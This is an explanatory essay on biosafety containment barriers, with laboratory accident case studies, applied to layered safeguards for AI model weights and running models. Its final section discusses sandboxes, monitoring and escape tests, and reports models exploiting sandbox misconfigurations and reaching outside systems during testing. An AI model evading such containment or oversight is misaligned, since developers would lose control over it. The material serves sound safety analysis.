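# Primary and secondary containment barriers in biosafety as a model for layered AI safeguards

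## What primary and secondary barriers are in a laboratory

Biosafety is the practice of working with disease-causing organisms without infecting the people who handle them or letting the organisms escape from the building. American guidance divides its physical safeguards into primary barriers, which are placed at the hazard itself, and secondary barriers, which are part of the building around it. AI developers face a similar problem. They train and test models that could do serious harm if a thief copied them or if a running model got into outside computers, and no single safeguard has proved reliable enough on its own. Some developers have already borrowed from biosafety (Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels), but they have mostly adopted the grading of hazards and less the placement of barriers.

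The standard American reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first issued in 1984 together with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The sixth edition came out in 2020 (CDC, 2020). Its foreword says the manual is advisory and not meant as a regulatory document, though it acknowledges that some people may use it as one. The manual's core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means that a laboratory works out what could go wrong in the specific procedure it plans to carry out and chooses precautions to fit.

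No seventh edition of BMBL had appeared by December 2026. CDC's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2026), about service animals in laboratories, still treats the sixth as the current text. Potts, an NIH biosafety official, called a seventh "an open question" in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, before the sixth was back from the printer. NIH may soon replace a related document, the NIH Guidelines on engineered DNA and RNA. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a new policy that would also cover natural human pathogens, toxins and prions, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026). Like the current guidelines, the policy would bind institutions as a condition of NIH funding, and it would not replace BMBL.

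The chapter on principles in the University of North Carolina (UNC) *Biological Safety Manual* closely follows BMBL's. Like BMBL, it uses "containment" broadly, to include barriers, working practices and protective clothing, and it ranks strict adherence to standard technique as the most important element. A primary barrier is a physical measure "placed directly at the level of the hazard", which here means the pathogen (BMBL's term is "biological agent"). Biosafety cabinets are the main example. Another is the sealed cup that holds a tube in a centrifuge, where a leak at high speed can throw out an infectious mist. Secondary barriers are the design and construction of the facility, including its ventilation, liquid waste treatment, access zones, anterooms and airlocks. According to UNC, both kinds protect the staff, the surrounding community and the environment, so the difference between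 them is their location.

### Inside a biosafety cabinet

A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated workbench with a window across the front and, in most designs, a gap below the window for the worker's arms. It is designed to catch splashes and aerosols, the fine airborne droplets that many routine procedures produce. BMBL's *Appendix A—Primary Containment for Biohazards* describes three classes of cabinet. In a Class II cabinet, moving air is the only barrier across the front opening.

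In a Type A2 biological safety cabinet, a fan pulls room air in through the front opening at an average of at least 100 feet per minute, or about half a metre per second. For the otherwise similar Type A1, the minimum is 75 feet per minute. In normal use, the room air drops into a grille along the front edge before it reaches the work, carrying back anything that was drifting towards the worker. Filtered air descends from above in a smooth, uniform stream. Two to six inches above the work surface, this stream splits between the front grille and a second one at the back, so little air passes sideways from one dish to the next.

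The fan then pushes the collected air into a space between two filters. Roughly 30 percent leaves through the exhaust filter, either into the room or outdoors, and is replaced by new air coming in at the front. The other 70 percent passes through the supply filter and flows down over the work again. Any compartment that holds contaminated air under pressure sits inside another at lower pressure, so a leak goes back into the cabinet.

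Both filters are high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, which remove at least 99.99 percent of particles about 0.3 micrometres across. Particles of that size are the hardest to catch, so the filters remove an even higher percentage of larger and smaller ones, including bacterial spores and viruses. Gases and chemical vapours pass through, so a cabinet that contains a virus very well may not contain solvent vapours at all.

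BMBL calls a Class II cabinet a partial barrier and describes the air curtain at its front opening as "quite fragile". The curtain moves at about one mile per hour, and a quick sweep of the arm, a colleague walking past, a door opening, or a portable fan can break it. Users should therefore move their arms in slowly and straight, wait about a minute before touching anything, work at least four inches behind the front grille, and never rest a sleeve or a page of notes on the grille. A certifier should test the cabinet at least once a year and again after any repair or move, since moving it can break the seals around its filters. Type B models also cannot work without the building's exhaust system.

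The three classes differ in what they protect:

- A Class I cabinet draws unfiltered room air across the work and filters it on the way out. The worker and the environment are safe from the pathogen, but the material in the cabinet is open to whatever floats in from the room.
- A Class II cabinet protects the worker, the environment and the material, within the limits of its air curtain.
- A Class III cabinet protects all three as well, and gives the first two the most protection available. It is a gas-tight box with a sealed window. The worker reaches in through heavy rubber gloves fixed to its wall, and materials enter and leave through a disinfectant tank or a double-door chamber. The exhaust passes through two HEPA filters in a row, or one filter and an incinerator. A dedicated exhaust system keeps the inside at lower pressure than the room, so that if a glove tears, air rushes in.

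A horizontal clean bench looks like a biological safety cabinet and has the same kind of filter, which is just as good, but it filters the air only before it crosses the work. The air then blows from the back of the bench, over the material and into the worker's face. This keeps the material clean but exposes the worker, and BMBL forbids using the bench with anything infectious.

### The building around it

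The secondary barriers of a high-containment laboratory begin with controlled access zones, which separate it from offices and public corridors. A person entering then passes through an anteroom, or at least two self-closing doors in series, so that one can stay shut while the other opens. At the highest containment level, airlocks with airtight doors serve this purpose, and the walls, floor and ceiling form a sealed inner shell.

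Airflow provides much of the remaining containment. The ventilation system extracts more air from the laboratory than it supplies, so air flows in from the adjacent space, including when someone opens the door. This tends to keep anything that has escaped from a cabinet inside the room. Air should flow through the whole facility from the cleanest areas to the most contaminated. BMBL makes inward airflow optional at biosafety level 2 and requires it at levels 3 and 4.

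Waste leaving the laboratory needs its own barrier. Solid waste goes through an autoclave, a chamber that sterilises with pressurised steam. In the most secure designs, the autoclave sits in the wall with a door on each side. *Agriculture Pathogen Biosafety*, which the US Department of Agriculture wrote for an earlier edition of BMBL, requires an interlock that keeps the outer door shut until the sterilising cycle has finished and prevents both doors from being open at once. Liquid from sinks and floor drains goes to a treatment system, which typically heats it before it reaches the sewer.

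### How the four levels combine them

A biosafety level is a fixed set of practices, equipment and building features. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from the biosafety professional association ABSA International, describes each level as including the one below it. The table lists the main additions at each level.

| Level | Suitable for | Working practices | Primary barriers and clothing | Secondary barriers |
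|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-known organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Standard technique, hand-washing, cleaning of surfaces | Gloves | A sink, adequate lighting |
| BSL-2 | Pathogens that cause human disease and pose moderate risk | Limited access, occupational health programme | Cabinet for any procedure that may splash or create an aerosol | Inward airflow optional |
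| BSL-3 | Pathogens that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled access; live material leaves in a container inside a container | Cabinet for all work with live pathogens; solid-front gowns, respirators as needed | Two self-closing doors in series, inward airflow, an autoclave within reach |
| BSL-4 | Frequently fatal pathogens with no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of critical systems | Class III cabinet, or Class II cabinet plus an air-supplied suit | Airlocks, sealed inner shell, dedicated ventilation, pass-through autoclave |

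BMBL puts the first barrier at the hazard and adds barriers in the building as the consequences of a leak grow worse. At BSL-2, the cabinet is used only for the procedures that need it, and the building is still close to an ordinary one. At BSL-3, the cabinet becomes the rule for all live material, and inward airflow becomes compulsory for the first time.

A pathogen's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level it needs. Authorities sort pathogens into four risk groups, according to how badly they harm a healthy adult and how readily they spread. UNC warns that a pathogen in Risk Group 3 does not automatically need a BSL-3 laboratory. WHO, in a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, calls a one-to-one match between risk groups and biosafety levels a misconception, because the risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff.

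The biosafety levels recommended in the sixth edition depend on more than the organism. For *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a soil bacterium that can infect people, ABSA International reports that the edition recommends BSL-3 for most handling of contaminated samples but BSL-2 for starting cultures from clinical specimens, so the level changes with the task. For the Central European type of tick-borne encephalitis virus, Potts reports that it recommends BSL-3 on condition that everyone at risk has been vaccinated, so the level depends partly on the immunity of the staff. The room and the practices can also be set at different levels, and some strains of *Chlamydia psittaci* may call for a BSL-2 room with BSL-3 practices. How much weight the risk group should carry is still unsettled in policy. In its August 2026 request, NIH asked whether risk groups or biosafety levels make the better starting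 point, particularly for genetically modified pathogens.

### When clothing or the building becomes the primary barrier

The definitions are easy to apply when the work fits in a cabinet. But people who collect samples in the field, dissect large animals or service laboratory equipment often cannot use one. UNC notes that protective clothing may then become the primary barrier. A respirator that serves as a backup to a working cabinet becomes the wearer's first protection against inhaling the pathogen when there is no cabinet.

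Calling a respirator a primary barrier stretches the wording a little. A cabinet encloses the hazard, whereas a respirator covers part of the worker and leaves the pathogen free to drift around the room. UNC allows for this by treating both hazard containment and direct worker protection as primary functions. But a technician's respirator gives the neighbours almost no protection. They depend on the laboratory's walls, which are absent in fieldwork.

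Researchers who study diseases of cattle and other livestock may have to keep infected animals loose in a room. Kansas State University's *Animal Biosafety Levels* explains that these animals cannot go into containment caging. The fifth edition of BMBL had a special category for this work, BSL-3-Agriculture, which the sixth edition renames ABSL-3Ag and supplements with versions at levels 2 and 4. According to USDA, the facility barriers in this work, "usually considered secondary barriers, now act as primary barriers".

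When the room takes over the cabinet's role, it is also built to specifications close to those of a Class III cabinet. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for ABSL-3 Ag Laboratories*, which federal inspectors use for the most tightly regulated pathogens, calls for two HEPA filters in series on the exhaust, an inward pressure gradient, and airtight seals around every pipe, duct and doorframe. Unlike a cabinet, the room has the worker inside with the pathogen, so staff usually shower on leaving the animal room and again on leaving the facility.

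USDA's text also covers the reverse change. Researchers may be able to study the same pathogen in small animals, which fit inside containment devices, and the room is then no longer the primary barrier. The room still needs sealed surfaces and often filtered exhaust, but USDA does not require a pressure decay test in this case. In that test, engineers seal the room, change its pressure and time how quickly the difference disappears.

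"Primary", then, describes a barrier's position relative to the hazard, not its type or quality. The primary barrier in a given procedure is the first one outwards from the pathogen. The containment beyond it also varies. A BSL-3-Agriculture zone usually sits inside a larger facility that runs at a lower level, a "box within a box", so there is still a building around the room. Where the zone is a separate building and its walls are treated as the primary barrier, there may be little further containment outside them.

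### Biosafety and biosecurity

All of this concerns accidents. The companion field of biosecurity deals with people who mean to take or misuse something. ABSA International describes its aim as preventing loss, theft or deliberate misuse, which can involve technology and research information as well as organisms. BMBL's chapter on biosecurity covers staff vetting, control of materials and cybersecurity.

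UNC holds that a containment strategy must incorporate both safety and security, but the same barrier rarely serves both equally well. Inward airflow contains aerosols but does not stop an employee from leaving with a vial in a pocket. A controlled access zone helps prevent theft and also keeps untrained visitors away from the bench. The two aims occasionally conflict, most obviously at emergency exits, where a door that opens at once is safer but less secure. USDA's specification for BSL-3-Agriculture resolves this conflict by requiring emergency exits that stay locked from the outside.

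## When a second barrier adds protection

A laboratory builds a specially ventilated room around its cabinet because it expects the cabinet to fail now and then. This reasoning assumes three things: any barrier sometimes fails, the room usually still works when the cabinet has failed, and a pathogen has to get past both to reach the outside. If all three are true, escapes will be much rarer than failures of either barrier. Few people dispute the first assumption, but the other two are less certain, because one fault can disable both the cabinet and the room, and some material leaves the laboratory by a route that crosses neither.

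### The arithmetic of two barriers

Suppose, for illustration, that a cabinet fails on 1 day in 100, and so does the room's ventilation. If the failures are independent, the ventilation is no more likely to fail on a day when the cabinet fails than on any other day. Both then fail on 1 day in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), or about once in 27 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both barriers on 1 day in 1,000. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Each barrier also fails independently on 9 days in 1,000, and these failures coincide on about 0.08 days in 1,000 (0.009 × 0.009). Both barriers therefore fail together on about 1.08 days in 1,000, or about once every two and a half years. That is roughly eleven times the rate if all failures were independent.

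The second barrier is still worth having, since the cabinet alone would fail on 10 days in 1,000. But more than nine-tenths of the double failures now come from the power cut. A third barrier on the same electricity supply would only reduce the rate at which all barriers fail from 1.08 to about 1.00 days in 1,000, whereas three independent barriers would all fail on only one day in a million. Halving the shared failures, with each barrier no more reliable overall than before, would reduce the rate for two barriers to about 0.59 days in 1,000. In this example, making the two existing barriers more independent helps far more than adding a third.

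The calculation also assumes that someone notices and repairs each failure the same day. If one barrier fails unnoticed, the laboratory depends on the other until someone finds and repairs the fault.

### A cabinet that depends on the building

The Type B2 biosafety cabinet shows how such a dependence arises. It handles small quantities of toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, so it recirculates none of its air. A fan in the cabinet blows filtered air down over the work, and the building's exhaust system draws out all of this air, along with room air that enters at the front. If the exhaust fails while the cabinet's fan keeps running, pressure builds in the cabinet and, as BMBL warns, air flows from the work area back into the laboratory. The worker may not notice, because the fan still sounds and feels much the same.

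The room's inward airflow also depends on exhaust. BMBL describes a dedicated exhaust system as preferable for Type B cabinets, and the arithmetic above supports this. If the cabinet and the room share an exhaust system, one fan failure can send contaminated air into the room and stop the inward airflow meant to keep it there.

One remedy is an interlock that switches off the cabinet's supply fan when a sensor detects that the exhaust flow has dropped too low. Manufacturers have fitted interlocks since the early 1980s, and laboratories can add them to older cabinets. BMBL also calls for an alarm, and for emergency power to the exhaust fan where the work is critical. The interlock keeps the cabinet from blowing air outwards, but it does not restore the air curtain, so the worker has to stop.

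Type A cabinets allow a more thorough remedy than the interlock, which limits the damage when the building's exhaust fails. Their own fan drives the exhaust, so they can contain a pathogen without help from the building. Some laboratories want to send the exhaust outdoors, usually because of chemical vapours. BMBL says they should never seal the duct directly to a Type A cabinet, because fluctuations in the building's exhaust would disturb the airflow inside. They should instead fit a canopy over the exhaust filter, with a gap of about an inch. When the building pulls harder, more room air enters through the gap, and the airflow in the cabinet stays roughly the same. The gap also keeps containment of the pathogen independent of the building's exhaust. If that exhaust stops, the cabinet's air spills into the room, but only after the filter has removed the pathogen. Vapours do get through,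 so the canopy needs an alarm too.

### Pirbright, 2007: leaking drains

In August 2007, vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a beef farm in Surrey, England. The infected cattle had been in a field about 4.5 kilometres from the Pirbright site, where the Institute for Animal Health studied the virus and the company Merial made vaccine from it. The strain dated from a 1967 outbreak and was not thought to be circulating in nature. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) had "very little doubt" that it came from one of the two facilities, but could not say which.

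The investigators found no fault in Merial's culture vessels or in either facility's air handling. Spratt's case against an airborne escape applies the layering argument to a real site. The virus would have had to get into the laboratory air, pass through two filters in a row and be carried by a wind blowing towards the farm. The wind blew in that direction for an extended period only on 23 July. Merial was centrifuging a batch of the strain that day, but there was no sign of a leak. A north-east wind does not damage filters, so it is reasonable to treat these events as independent, and Spratt judged the route very unlikely.

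Merial grew two 6,000-litre batches of virus during the likely infection period, about a million times as much as the institute used. It treated the liquid waste with citric acid, but its site director thought that up to a tenth of the virus might remain in the cell debris, and such debris can interfere with disinfectants. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99 percent of that remaining virus, about a billion infectious units would still have gone down the drain. A dose of about a dozen inhaled units is enough to infect half of exposed cattle. Neither Merial nor the regulator had data showing how well the acid worked on this waste.

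The site's design allowed for some live virus at this stage. The drains led to a treatment plant that held the liquid in caustic soda for 24 hours, and the regulator counted the pipes to the plant as part of the containment. The pipes were old, with misaligned joints, corrosion and tree roots growing through them. The barriers around the virus in the laboratories had held, as far as anyone could tell, but the pipes, a secondary barrier, leaked waste before it reached the treatment plant.

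In *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, judged it likely that waste water carried live virus into the soil, perhaps helped by July's heavy rain. It thought construction vehicles then probably carried the soil past the farm. Spratt also thought a leak was the most likely source, but was more cautious about the rest of this explanation. Nobody had shown by experiment that live virus had entered the pipe from Merial, and Spratt warned that the cause might never be established.

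The institute and Merial relied on the same drains, but the institute's biological safety officer did not know that Merial expected its waste to contain live virus. Merial's pre-treatment of the waste was adequate only if the pipes were sound. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), HSE concluded that Merial had met its responsibility to pre-treat the waste, even though live virus had probably entered the drains from its plant.

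No alarm or inspection revealed the escape. Farm staff or vets saw the first signs of illness in the cattle on 29 July, five days before the diagnosis was confirmed. Spratt thought that if live virus was regularly entering the pipes, it had probably been leaking for months or even years. The organisations on the site had been writing to one another about replacing the pipes since 2003, but had not found the money. The environment department, Defra, licensed and inspected the site and funded about 65 percent of the institute's work. In its *Sixth Report*, Parliament's Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills wrote that the regulator's failings had apparently contributed to the outbreak. Defra officials accepted that regulation could improve but denied that it was responsible for the release.

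### CDC, 2014: anthrax that staff believed dead

In June 2014, staff at CDC's Atlanta campus may have taken live anthrax out of containment even though the biosafety cabinet and the room both worked. According to an internal review by CDC (2014), a scientist in a BSL-3 laboratory prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria for a machine that identifies species by their proteins. All the work took place in the cabinet, but the machine was elsewhere, so the scientist had to kill the bacteria before moving them to ordinary BSL-2 laboratories.

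The scientist followed a chemical method that colleagues had used on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax bacteria form spores, which are much harder to kill. After ten minutes of treatment, the scientist spread some of each extract on a plate of nutrients and checked for growth 24 hours later, although the colleagues had waited 48 hours. Nothing had grown, so the extracts left the BSL-3 laboratory, and over the following week some went on to two other laboratories.

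The scientist had meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the autoclave door and put them back in the incubator. Seven days later, a second scientist came to dispose of them and found anthrax growing on one. CDC acknowledged in its review that nobody would have discovered the incident if the autoclave door had opened.

The material that left had spent 24 hours in the chemicals instead of ten minutes, so it was much less likely to be alive. In later tests, the longer treatment killed all the ordinary cells and nearly all the spores, with four colonies growing from 50,000 spores. CDC considered it extremely unlikely that anyone was exposed. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, Frieden, then CDC's director, told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics to 81 staff, that about half of them turned out to have had no possible exposure, and that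 nobody had shown symptoms.

Laboratories routinely let dead samples out of containment, so a stronger cabinet or a tighter room would have made no difference. For these samples, containment depended on the test for live bacteria and on the people who interpreted it. The receiving laboratories did not require written proof that a sample was dead, so there was no second check. CDC's reforms added one by requiring both the sending and receiving laboratories to confirm that the material is dead. This guards against a mistake by one laboratory, but both can make the same mistake if they use the same unsuitable test.

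The same laboratory had already sent out anthrax samples in 2006 that it wrongly believed were dead, and it had introduced new procedures as a result. Those procedures covered DNA preparations, but the 2014 extracts were of protein.

### Lanzhou, 2019: expired disinfectant

A factory in Lanzhou, China, made a livestock vaccine from a live, weakened strain of *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis. It grew the bacteria in closed fermenters, which have to release gas, and disinfected the gas on the way out. From 24 July to 20 August 2019, the factory released gas that still carried live bacteria, and the wind blew it towards a veterinary research institute. The official notice, which appears in full in Huanqiu's *甘肃通报兰州兽研所布病事件* (2019), attributes the bacteria's survival to expired disinfectant.

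The fermenter worked as intended, but the disinfection of its exhaust failed. The notice describes no other barrier between that treatment and the open air. A filter after the disinfection stage might have caught the bacteria, and it would not have failed for the same reason, because a filter does not depend on the age of a chemical.

The failure came to light only on 28 November, 100 days after the release ended, when two students at the research institute tested positive for antibodies. By 25 December, laboratories had confirmed 181 positive results at the institute, with one person showing symptoms. The notice predicted no large numbers of positives around the factory, because the bacteria could not drift far and the dose was low.

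That prediction was wrong. The National Health Commission's *Lanzhou provides compensation, treatment to brucella patients* (2020) reports that 3,245 of almost 22,000 people tested in the city by September 2020 were positive. By the end of November, the total was 10,528 of about 68,000, according to Jo's *Brucellosis Outbreak Caused by Negligence at Chinese Vaccine Factory*. A positive test shows past exposure, not necessarily illness, and some of these people may have been exposed elsewhere. But about 15 percent were positive, compared with 2.24 percent of people in high-risk groups, such as livestock workers, in one district of the city in 2018. The people tested were not a random sample, so the true number exposed is uncertain.

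### How well the standards work

Three accidents cannot show how often containment fails. That would take counts of both failures and opportunities for failure, and both counts are poor. Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. Zoppè (2022), in *High-level biocontainment laboratories*, cites an estimate of more than 3,000 BSL-3 laboratories in 86 countries, and notes that even BSL-4 laboratories, which are far fewer, are difficult to count precisely.

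The count of failures is probably worse. People discovered the failure at Pirbright through sick cattle, the one at Lanzhou through students' blood tests, and the one at CDC through a stuck door. Similar failures that harmed nobody, or that nobody traced back to a laboratory, would not appear in any record. Laboratories may also not report the failures they do find, so a rise in reports is hard to interpret. Frieden told Congress that more reports in future could be a sign of a better safety culture. That may well be right, but more reports could also mean that safety had declined.

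Hadshar (2023), in *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, concluded that the evidence base for these standards is poor, and was 90 percent confident of still thinking so after another 40 hours of work. The overview is based on about 40 hours of reading and interviews, and this finding rests largely on one unnamed expert. The reasons are still convincing. The standards rarely require laboratories to report results in a comparable form, and nobody can run an experiment on rare disasters. An expert in the overview also commented that much of the field is "flying ~blind" without figures such as incidents per laboratory per year.

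A standard may work even if the evidence for it is poor, and some of the components are well understood. Annual cabinet tests, for instance, could provide a failure rate for a single barrier to replace the invented 1 in 100. They are much less useful for estimating how often two barriers fail together, because a cabinet can pass its test and still depend on the same exhaust fan as the room.

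## How the distinction applies to model weights and development environments

AI developers began by borrowing the graded levels. In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a policy built on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). Each level matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards that a model with them would need. ASL-1 covered models that clearly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2 and defined ASL-3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. It postponed defining ASL-4 and above because nobody had yet built such systems, whereas BSL-4, as Anthropic pointed out, covers pathogens that already exist.

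At first, "ASL-3" could mean either the safeguards or a model that needed them, which blurred biosafety's distinction between a pathogen's risk group and a laboratory's biosafety level. In October 2024, Anthropic reserved the term for the safeguards. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, moved further from the biosafety model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), that version dropped the escalating tiers and the commitment to pause development but kept the ASL-3 protections already in place. Version 3.4, the latest update to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and uses ASLs only for existing protections. For future models, Anthropic considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and asks what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low. This approach is arguably closer than the fixed levels to BMBL's principle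 of assessing each procedure, but it gives outsiders less to check.

*Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes borrowing more of BMBL, including its six-step risk assessment and four biosafety levels. It also suggests adapting the manual's summaries of individual pathogens to tell businesses how to use particular AI models safely. The author, who claims no expertise in biosafety, tentatively compares a pathogen's infectivity with a model's ability to copy itself. The post discusses containment as a general principle but not where the barriers should be placed.

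Delinea's *Securing autonomous agents* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. The primary barrier is Leash, which Delinea compares to a biosafety cabinet. Leash encloses the agent on the machine where it runs and checks which files the agent opens and which tools it calls. The secondary barrier is a proxy, a server between the agent and a company's databases, which Delinea compares to directional airflow and a sealed room. Delinea is a security company and sells the products it describes as these barriers, although Leash is open source.

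The proxy inspects the agent's actual traffic rather than relying on the agent's account of what it is doing. Delinea argues that the proxy would therefore still work if someone had misconfigured or disabled the sandbox. A second barrier should be independent of the first in this way, but Delinea offers no test results, and the independence depends on how the two are installed. If one administrator account can change the rules for both Leash and the proxy, anyone who steals its password can defeat both. The map also leaves out theft of the model itself, which has its own, separate barriers.

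### Theft of the weights and escape of a running model

A company that develops advanced models has to guard against two risks. A thief may copy the weights and run the model elsewhere without the company's safeguards, or a running model may act outside its task, for instance by breaking into other computers. Theft corresponds to a biosecurity problem, while a model acting outside its task is more like an escape from a laboratory. Anthropic's 2023 policy put both under "containment risks", but the hazard and its primary barrier are in different places in the two cases.

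The primary barriers against theft belong at the file that holds the weights. The most obvious is encryption, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key. But encrypting the stored file does not protect the weights in use, because a chip ordinarily needs them in readable form to run the model. Confidential computing narrows this gap by using special hardware to protect the weights while the chip works on them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and reported overwhelming agreement that this would be a major improvement. The technique was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

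Another primary barrier is a narrow interface. Most people who work with a model need its answers but don't need to read its weights. RAND therefore recommends that staff reach the weights only through software that allows a few simple operations and makes copying difficult. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A narrow interface makes this choice less difficult because more people can use the weights without being able to take them.

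Two-person authorisation covers the remaining cases in which someone needs direct access. As described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs the second person's approval.

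The secondary barriers against theft surround the weights file and include separate networks, limits on outbound data, and guards and locks at the data centre. Anthropic (2026) also lists plans, first published in 2024, for decoys such as fake model weights, which reveal an intruder who accesses them.

These protections don't cover copies of the weights kept elsewhere. RAND warns that a thief can steal the weights from a less secure copy, however good the rest of the system is. CDC's anthrax samples likewise ended up outside containment even though the cabinet and the room were working. A developer therefore needs to know where every copy is, including those at the cloud companies that run its models. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls.

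For a running model, the primary barrier consists of the sandbox and the permissions that determine which files, tools and network addresses the model can use. The secondary barriers are the boundary of the research network, control over credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open other systems) and monitoring. Monitoring contains a model only if a person or an automated system acts on the alarm in time.

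A well-designed sandbox can still be misconfigured. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that models had used various misconfigurations in its sandboxes. It also reported that no model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though this finding does not cover the 2026 incidents in which models under test reached real outside systems. Anthropic moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and began asking unreleased models to try to escape, so that it could find and fix weaknesses. These escape tests resemble the yearly test of a biosafety cabinet, except that the model, which is the hazard being contained, carries out the test.

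The same control can be primary for one hazard and secondary for the other:

| Control | Against theft of the weights | Against a running model acting outside its task |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and narrow interfaces | Primary | Secondary: they obstruct a model that has left its sandbox and tries to copy its own weights |
| Two-person authorisation | Primary | Secondary, for the same reason |
| Sandbox and permissions | Secondary: they hold back an intruder who has taken over a test environment | Primary |
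| Network boundary, credentials, monitoring | Secondary | Secondary |
| Limits on outbound data | Secondary | Secondary, mainly against copying of the weights |
| Guards and locks at the site | Secondary | Little direct effect |

Developers already use some controls for both purposes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security next to sandboxing among the measures that could block harm by a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend). Two-person authorisation is the first line of defence for an engineer who manages the weights, but for one who runs tests on the model it is a backup, needed only if a test has already gone wrong.

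### Limits on outbound data

In 2025, Anthropic introduced a secondary barrier that exploits the size of model weights by limiting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them. It described the limits as preliminary and considered them more experimental than most of its 100-plus other new controls, which followed established practice at security-conscious companies.

The time needed to copy a file out is its size divided by the speed of the connection. In 2024, RAND put the size of leading models' weights in the terabytes. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, probably before anyone had read the first alert. At 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take about 11.6 days.

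The slower limit is useful only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. If the security team stops the transfer after one day, the thief has about 86 gigabytes, or less than 9 percent of the file. Anthropic says it aims for a limit low enough to make theft very difficult to complete before detection, even if the attacker has otherwise broken deeply into its systems. The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage that a laboratory lacks, because a small fraction of a model's weights is of little use, while a tiny dose of virus can be enough to infect an animal.

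The estimate of 11.6 days also applies only if the thief sends the full file through a single connection. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, which would somewhat reduce the model's quality, would need only 2.9 days. Ten connections, each limited to 1 megabyte a second, could carry the original file in less than 28 hours, so the limit has to apply to all routes combined. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the guards and locks still matter.

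The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about limits on outbound data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views may be right for different systems, since a computer that only sends written answers to users needs much less outbound capacity than one from which researchers regularly move large files. Anthropic found that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection of attacks. It has also said that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits are a step towards this.

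Limits on outbound data do much less to contain a running model that isn't trying to copy out its own weights. The commands needed to break into another computer may take up only a few kilobytes, which a limit of 1 megabyte a second would barely delay. To stop them, a developer has to restrict where data can go as well as how much can leave.

### RAND's security levels and what developers promise

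Much of the current discussion of weight security uses a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, reflect the attacker that a system should be able to stop, whereas biosafety levels reflect the pathogen and the procedure. SL1 and SL2 cover the more basic protections, and SL2 still leaves out insider threats. The table lists selected measures from SL3 to SL5 and divides them into measures at the weights and measures around them, a division that RAND does not make.

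| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | At the weights | Around the weights | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interface, approval by several people | Locked or guarded data centres, searches for intruders and devices | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, special hardware for external interfaces | Isolated storage, output limits enforced by hardware | 4 |
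| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Mathematical verification of key hardware | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

RAND requires the layers to be independent. A hundred controls that all rely on the same login system may amount to only a few layers, because an attacker who takes over that system disables many of them at once. This is another example of common-cause failure. Strength against one kind of attack also does not make up for weakness against another. For example, RAND says that preventing unauthorised software from running does not compensate for poor physical security. Every route to the weights therefore needs several successive layers.

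The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The levels are therefore a structured summary of expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often a system at each level resists attack.

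Developers now use the scale mainly to state goals. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. It does not promise to reach that level on its own, but it firmly commits to maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which aim to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. When Anthropic introduced these protections in 2025, it put state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside their scope. The main difference between its commitment and its recommendation is therefore protection against state intelligence services. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic has also started "moonshot" research projects on security.

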